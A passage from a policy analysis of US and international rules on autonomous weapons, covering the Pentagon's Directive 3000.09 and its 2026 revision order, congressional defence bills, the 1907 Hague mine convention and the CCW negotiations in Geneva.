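The Phalanx exemption depends on an operator being able to stop the gun before it does unacceptable damage. Because the operator has only seconds to judge a shot, they can usefully intervene only beforehand, by giving a hold-fire command.

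The policy requires testing the missile but not an unarmed boat's classifier, even if a missile crew uses the boat's track as an aim point.

Once armed, the boat comes under the directive. It counts as autonomous because it is permitted to attack a class of vessel after losing its link, and the exemptions for supervised defence cannot apply because nobody can then stop it. A regional commander could not avoid review by changing the settings at sea, since commanders need senior approval to use or modify a weapon in this way.

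The program could avoid the review if the boat held its fire whenever the link failed, or attacked only a flotilla that an operator had selected beforehand. It could perhaps also avoid the review through its stated plan for using the boat, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on how the forces intend to use it, even if the weapon can do more. The Altius drones that Just Security discussed could count as semi-autonomous if the stated plan is for an operator to choose every target. Only orders would then keep the drones from choosing targets on their own, and orders are much quicker to change than hardware.

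### Why targeting software largely falls outside

The directive mostly does not apply to Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them. The directive does cover software that finds and ranks targets when it is part of a weapon, so the same program could need testing under the directive aboard an armed boat but not in a headquarters.

The directive would have done little to protect the school in Minab, because the error was in the target file and a Tomahawk that flies to coordinates someone has chosen is at most semi-autonomous.

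*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research organisation CSIS, argues that the software connecting the steps from detection to attack should itself count as a weapon system. This would close the gap but could cover too much, because Maven also handles maps and intelligence reports, and three senior officials could not review every update to it. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that identify, rank or recommend targets.

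Members of the House of Representatives have proposed a milder measure. The committee text of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports or materially influences decisions to use force, including target development and engagement recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

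### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Hegseth had begun to revisit older restraints in January. The Arms Control Association reported that he ordered the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models.

In April, without announcing it, the military approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official guide to choosing what to attack. Bloomberg later reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine says current systems have a human in the loop who initiates actions, while in future systems AI would initiate actions and humans on the loop would monitor them. It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

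The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and that the military needs clear ethical guidelines, which the document does not supply. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. A Joint Staff spokesperson called the changes significant and said they reflected several years of work, including on reducing harm to civilians.

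The chapter on AI describes a possible future and does not authorise any weapon. A system that initiated attacks under human monitoring would still need senior approval under the 2023 directive, unless it was purely defensive or otherwise exempt.

### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had no fixed schedule for revision before this.

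The memorandum gives little instruction on what to change. The update must respect the chain of command and fit a broader policy of adopting AI faster, using commercial technology, keeping systems reliable and controllable, and holding commanders accountable. Trump did not say whether to keep the standard of human judgment. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor on the loop could meet that definition without approving any attack.

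Oddly, officials had to revise the weapons policy within 90 days but had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. A classified annex to the memorandum was also due within 90 days, so some of the new rules may never become public.

Three months after the September deadline, no revised directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. If it is late, the 2023 text presumably still applies.

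When a new version appears, its definition of a "specific target group" will matter more than any general statement about human responsibility. If a type of vessel could count as such a group, the boat that attacks every vessel of one type after losing its link would be reclassified as semi-autonomous without any change to its software, and would no longer need senior review.

### Arguments for loosening the rules

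The White House argues that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while competitors developed AI for war with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy could be outdated within six months and that the United States must be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. Autonomous weapons could keep working when an enemy jams their communication links. In another 2018 paper, the US government argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians.

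The directive already exempts supervised missile defences from senior review, so the need for speed is a weaker reason to change it for them than for attacks in jammed waters, where a weapon that must wait for an operator may be useless. Weapons that an enemy fields with fewer checks may not work. An American weapon that an enemy can easily fool would also give US forces little advantage, however quickly they field it.

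The complaint about slow reviews may be justified. The Army wants to speed up several autonomous systems, including combat vehicles, and field them by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Many more programs may soon be waiting for the same few officials. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published how many weapons it has reviewed, how long the reviews took or how many it rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay comes from approvals, testing or money.

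If approvals are the problem, the Pentagon could give officials a deadline without changing the tests. It could also borrow from Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials will issue conditional or time-limited approvals when tests point to a low or manageable risk. Similarly, an armed boat could get temporary approval to operate in a closed area without fishing boats while testing continued, and lose it if the results were bad.

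### Arguments for keeping the safeguards

Senator Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the presidential order (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that follow a wrong recommendation from decision-support software. He also asked which staff would assess the risks to civilians, and whether the United States had told its allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He requested answers by 26 June, but had received none when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he wrote, before the deadline.

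The usual debate over speed leaves out the question of allies. American forces abroad depend on other governments for bases and permission to fly over their territory. An enemy who worked out how to fool a hastily fielded weapon could make it kill local civilians or allied soldiers, in the hope that the host government would expel the Americans.

An enemy could easily trick the armed boat without hacking anything, by jamming its link and then luring or sending a local fishing boat along a course that fits the attack rule. The directive requires testing against an enemy who adapts, so a program that followed it should look for this weakness before deploying the boat. For a navy that relies on foreign ports, the time saved by cutting those tests would not be worth the risk.

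Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls for stronger safeguards and treats the Pentagon's break with Anthropic as a clear sign that the department is unlikely to uphold meaningful ones. The dispute was over a supplier's contract, so it is only indirect evidence of how carefully officials review weapons. The targeting doctrine is more direct evidence of the direction the military expects to take, though it also contains cautions.

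Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the revision because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He is probably right about friendly fire, since commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that kill their own troops. That incentive is weaker when a weapon mistakenly harms foreign civilians, so the outside check is needed more in those cases.

### The defence bills and the Autonomous Warfare Command

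Horowitz also said that Congress could put the central role of human decisions into law. The Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would partly do this. It would forbid the military to let AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law. A defence secretary could not delete a requirement in a statute, but the bill does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the Pentagon would still largely decide what satisfies that requirement.

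On 22 July the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate's version had stalled eight days earlier, when a motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. In November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Democratic majorities start again.

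Hegseth announced on 30 September that the Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command for all the armed forces. It is separate from Southcom's similarly named command for Latin America. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planning team, Project Agincourt, wants the command to start work by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January.

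Trump can establish the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, the National Law Review explains, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander. The budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may also need legislation. If Congress does not provide them, the planners wrote, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. The people responsible for fielding weapons quickly would then also judge whether those weapons are ready. Under the current directive, the Pentagon's separate test office, DOT&E, sets standards and evaluates the weapons it oversees. If Congress creates the new command, keeping DOT&E's role would preserve a separate assessment of readiness.

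### What Congress and the public can find out

The public learns almost nothing about individual reviews. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

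Congress's defence committees receive more, under three laws.

| What the Pentagon must report | When | What it must include |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the directive | Within 30 days | A description of the change and the reasons for it |
| Approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 | A comprehensive account, including legal reviews |
| Waivers under the directive | Within 30 days of each waiver | The reason, the weapon or technology, and the expected duration |

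The committees should therefore know if the Pentagon has quietly revised the directive. The U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* also applies to any directive that replaces this one. Notices must be unclassified, but the Pentagon can put sensitive details in a classified annex. It has 30 days to send a notice, which is longer than the opening phase of many wars, so forces may already be using the weapon when the committees learn of the waiver.

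None of these rules clearly requires officials to notify Congress when they decide that a weapon needs no senior review. The directive requires programs to document that decision before development and again before operational use, but not to send it to Congress. If the Pentagon widened the exemptions, it would need fewer waivers and the committees would receive fewer notices, even as more weapons selected their own targets.

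The public record of the attack on Bandar Abbas doesn't establish whether the Corsairs needed senior approval or a waiver. They needed one or the other if they searched the harbour and picked a vessel themselves, but not if an operator chose the submarine. In the second case, the committees would not necessarily have received a notice.

The Pentagon could publish yearly totals of reviews, rejections, waivers and exemption decisions, along with the average review time, without identifying any weapons. Readers could also use these figures to test the administration's claim that the reviews are too slow.

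## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

The US directive binds only American forces. The oldest international rule for weapons that attack ships without a person choosing the target dates from 1907 and covers naval mines. Diplomats have discussed rules for newer autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years.

### The 1907 rule on mines and torpedoes

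In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose and sank Chinese fishing and coastal boats, some of them after the fighting had ended. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII, which set the one-hour limit on drifting contact mines. It also requires moored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their target.

These rules control how long and in what condition a weapon stays dangerous, but not what it hits. A mine that stays moored can blow up a ferry as easily as a battleship. The ferry's main protection is a separate duty to take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and to announce danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

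The convention has worked best where engineers could build the rule into the weapon, for example with a switch that disarms a mine when its cable goes slack, and less well where it relied on restraint. It forbids navies to lay contact mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of stopping merchant ships, so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose. The two sides in the First World War laid more than 200,000 mines. In 1939 Germany began using magnetic mines, which the convention does not mention. Built-in safeguards can also fail, as when a drifting mine damaged a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea in September 2022.

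### Eleven principles and a two-tier approach

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict some weapons, such as incendiary bombs, and ban blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

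In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, and states should review whether new weapons are lawful. Another principle is that the technology should not be described in human terms. The principles do not prohibit any weapon or specify what an operator must know or do.

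Most later proposals had two tiers, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and limit the use of all others. The main dispute about the ban is whether it should add anything to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians. The ICRC wants the ban to go further and cover any autonomous weapon that targets people.

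### From meaningful human control to "control and human judgment"

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted human control over each attack and set out three conditions in its papers. The operator must have enough information about the target area and why the system suggested a particular target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

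Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because it was vague enough for them to agree on it while meaning different things. Later texts kept the idea of control but required less of the human operator.

| Wording | What it would require |
|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" over individual attacks (Article 36, 2013) | The operator understands the target and its surroundings, and starts each attack |
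| Human responsibility "must be retained" (guiding principles, 2019) | Someone is responsible for the decision, but needs no particular knowledge |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (draft, December 2025) | Those responsible can anticipate the weapon's effects and limit its targets, time, area and number of attacks |
| "Control and human judgment" (agreed text, September 2026) | People exercise control directly or indirectly, which could mean through limits set before launch |

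The warship operator who has ten seconds, a red symbol and no camera picture would have too little information to pass Article 36's test, but could satisfy the 2019 principle because somebody would still be responsible. The commander of an armed boat that loses its link might satisfy the 2025 wording by choosing a small area and a short time, even though nobody would see the vessel it attacked.

### What the expert group agreed in September

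The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It would prohibit using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, and that people can switch it off in time "and/or" that it disarms itself. Because of the "and/or", a boat with no communications link could comply by disarming itself, much as a drifting mine must under the 1907 rule.

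The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later. The group made concessions to reach consensus. The July draft still contained the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, and it required systems to be predictable, reliable and traceable. Brazil complained at the preparatory meeting that the final text no longer mentioned any of these three qualities and that its prohibitions were weaker. Austria said "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

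The definition of an autonomous weapon fared better. In a UN transcript of the last day's session, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded the delegations' understanding that whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Under this definition, people who choose a particular formation of ships have chosen the targets, but if they name only a class of ship and the system decides which ones to attack, the weapon is autonomous.

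The American directive makes the same distinction between a formation and a class, but its classification also depends on how forces intend to use the weapon. A drone that can pick its own targets but is meant to wait for an operator could therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive and as autonomous in the Geneva negotiations.

The text has little legal force. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require "constant direct human control" of a weapon in every phase of use. The December draft also left each state to investigate incidents through its own "internal mechanisms", an arrangement that served the families of Flight 752 badly.

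### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The ICRC called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that a person's presence triggers or whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

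The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target but be an ordinary bus by the afternoon, and a weapon activated at dawn may not detect the change. According to the ICRC, this restriction was in earlier drafts but was later removed.

In its longer position paper, the ICRC also calls for limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. It wants states to use the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and says a person should supervise it and be able to intervene in time. Where necessary, the weapon should destroy or disarm itself.

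These limits are close to what navies and armies mostly do already. The same paper reports that forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC's limits would therefore change little for most forces today and would mainly affect the weapons they want next.

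### Three systems under the draft rules

An automatic gun such as Phalanx, on a crewed warship, is an autonomous weapon under the December draft. It meets nearly every proposed limit because its targets are missiles, its range is short, and an operator can order it to hold fire. The crew would have to keep it off when civilian vessels are within range, and limiting its targets to missiles protects a passing jet only if the gun can tell a jet from a missile.

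A harder case is an uncrewed boat that a navy sends far out to sea with orders to attack any enemy destroyer it finds in a set area over the next 48 hours. The boat is autonomous under the chair's interpretation because the navy has specified a type of ship rather than a particular one. Destroyers are military by nature, and the limits on area, time and number of attacks (one) would meet much of what the draft requires. The ICRC's ban on targeting people would not apply, because the target profile represents a ship.

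But a destroyer's shape does not show which navy it belongs to, because allied and neutral navies sometimes operate the same class as the enemy. A ship whose crew has surrendered may also look the same as before. Someone watching the boat's camera could catch the mistake in either case, which is a good reason for the ICRC to want supervision as well as limits. The draft's "and/or" would let the navy go without supervision if the boat disarmed itself after 48 hours.

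A patrol drone that looks for armed speedboats among fishing boats would fail the ICRC's test both because a speedboat becomes a military target only through its use and because civilians are all around. The December draft is less clear on whether such a drone would be allowed, because it restricts autonomous weapons to "military objects" and an armed speedboat may be one at that moment.

Suppose a drone assesses each of 200 fishing boats once an hour for ten hours, and wrongly labels a boat as an attacker in one of every 1,000 assessments. It would attack an average of two fishing boats per patrol. Its commander could claim to have anticipated that effect, but would struggle to show that anyone had verified the targets. The draft would probably forbid the patrol, though only after an argument about what "anticipated and limited" means. The September text leaves more of that argument to existing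 law.

### Whether empty seas and skies justify looser rules

There is a good case for looser rules where civilians are rare. If the destroyer-hunting boat still mistakes one civilian ship in 1,000 for a target but meets only one civilian ship a day, it would attack a civilian ship about once every 1,000 days. Warships are larger and more distinctive than fighters in a city, and no one lives in the open ocean. Strict rules there could push navies to use less precise weapons that are clearly not autonomous, or to ignore the rules.

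The case against is that enemy warships may be even rarer than civilian ships. If the boat meets one civilian ship a day and one enemy destroyer a year, it would attack about 0.37 civilian ships for every destroyer, so roughly 27 per cent of its attacks would hit civilians. A single mistake can also kill many people. If nobody survives, an attack on an airliner carrying 200 people kills as many people as 40 attacks on fishing boats with crews of five. And when a war closes a strait, hundreds of merchant ships may turn up on a route that was nearly empty the month before.

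Civilian air traffic is thin over much of the ocean but concentrated along known routes, and all three airliners in the earlier cases were on scheduled flights. Controllers know where most airliners should be, but no one knows this for most fishing boats. The information helps only if the crew or the software receives it.

Sparse traffic seems a good reason to let a weapon operate for longer or over a larger area, but it does not justify a vaguer target description or skipping the identity check, because a ship is no more likely to be an enemy when the sea around it is empty. "At sea" and "in the air" are also too broad to be useful categories, since they cover both mid-ocean and the busy Strait of Hormuz.

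### The Review Conference in November

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end, and no other state backed it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference president suggested two years for a binding protocol; Britain, Germany and France were said to favour negotiations that left the legal status open; and the United States wanted five years for a non-binding text, Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*.

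The result was closest to the European proposal. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). They must do so "by consensus", according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), so each state keeps its veto.

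The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The outcome goes further than the old mandate, under which states formulated only "elements" of an instrument. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

### What the main states want

The United States says existing law is enough. In a working paper of 4 November, described by the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, it argued that states can adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for members and non-members. It also argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. The argument about speed has some merit, since the 1907 convention's rules on mines still cover only contact mines. But a government can also abandon a non-binding rule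 quickly, perhaps when the rule becomes inconvenient.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control. If each state does so, it is hard to see what would count as a violation.

In its short statement, China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In a 2022 paper, it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, any weapon with an off switch would be acceptable, and the ban would cover almost no weapons that a navy would want to buy.

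Britain long held that no new treaty on autonomous weapons was needed. Its older military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand a commander's intent, so no existing weapon qualified. In September it joined the consensus on a definition that covers weapons already in service, and by November it was reportedly willing to negotiate an instrument that might become binding, though that is still far from supporting a treaty.

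India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. It now accepts the September elements as a foundation but wants the group to continue deliberating. It also warns against stigmatising new technology or creating a second set of rules elsewhere.

A large majority of states want a treaty, though counts differ because they measure different things. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries support a binding instrument. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, just over half the membership.

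Singapore made the best argument for waiting, that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build these weapons. Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet production and trade fell sharply. Since 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left that treaty because they fear Russia, so a ban that a dangerous neighbour rejects may not hold in a crisis. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably restrain exports and its members' forces, but do much less in a war between major powers.

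### The General Assembly's resolutions

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a decision, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. In 2023 it asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, and in 2024 it called for consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

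If the Geneva talks fail in 2028, a majority of states could use the UN General Assembly to start treaty negotiations without the consent of Washington or Moscow, as states did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. South Africa and South Korea, which disagree about much else in this debate, both warned in September against splitting the work between forums.

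A separate resolution of December 2024, led by the Netherlands and South Korea, deals with military AI in general. It affirms that international law applies throughout the life of such systems, from design to use, and asks for governments' views on the risks and benefits. It is broad enough to cover software that only recommends targets, but it sets no limits on such software.

### The gap over decision-support systems

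The proposed rules for autonomous weapons do not cover systems in which a person approves the attack. The ICRC's position paper excludes decision-support systems, and the expert group's definition covers only systems that can engage a target without an operator's intervention. A treaty based on these proposals would not have applied to the targeting software behind the strike on the school in Minab.

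It would also give governments an incentive to avoid the limits by adding human approval. A navy whose patrol drone could not meet the limits might remove its ability to fire without approval and have an operator approve each attack in ten seconds. The drone would then fall outside the treaty, although the fishing boats might be no safer. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons, where nobody approves the individual attack. It left out software that recommends attacks for an operator to approve, where the risk of the operator accepting a wrong recommendation is at least as great.

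There are reasons to negotiate decision support separately from autonomous weapons. Decision support ranges from maps to ranked target lists, agreeing on a definition could take years, and states that oppose any treaty would welcome the delay. It may be better to write a separate text that applies the least disputed duties in the December draft to target recommendations. These duties include understandable displays, training in the software's limits, realistic tests and the investigation of incidents. States could begin that work through the General Assembly's discussions on military AI while the experts in Geneva negotiate about weapons.
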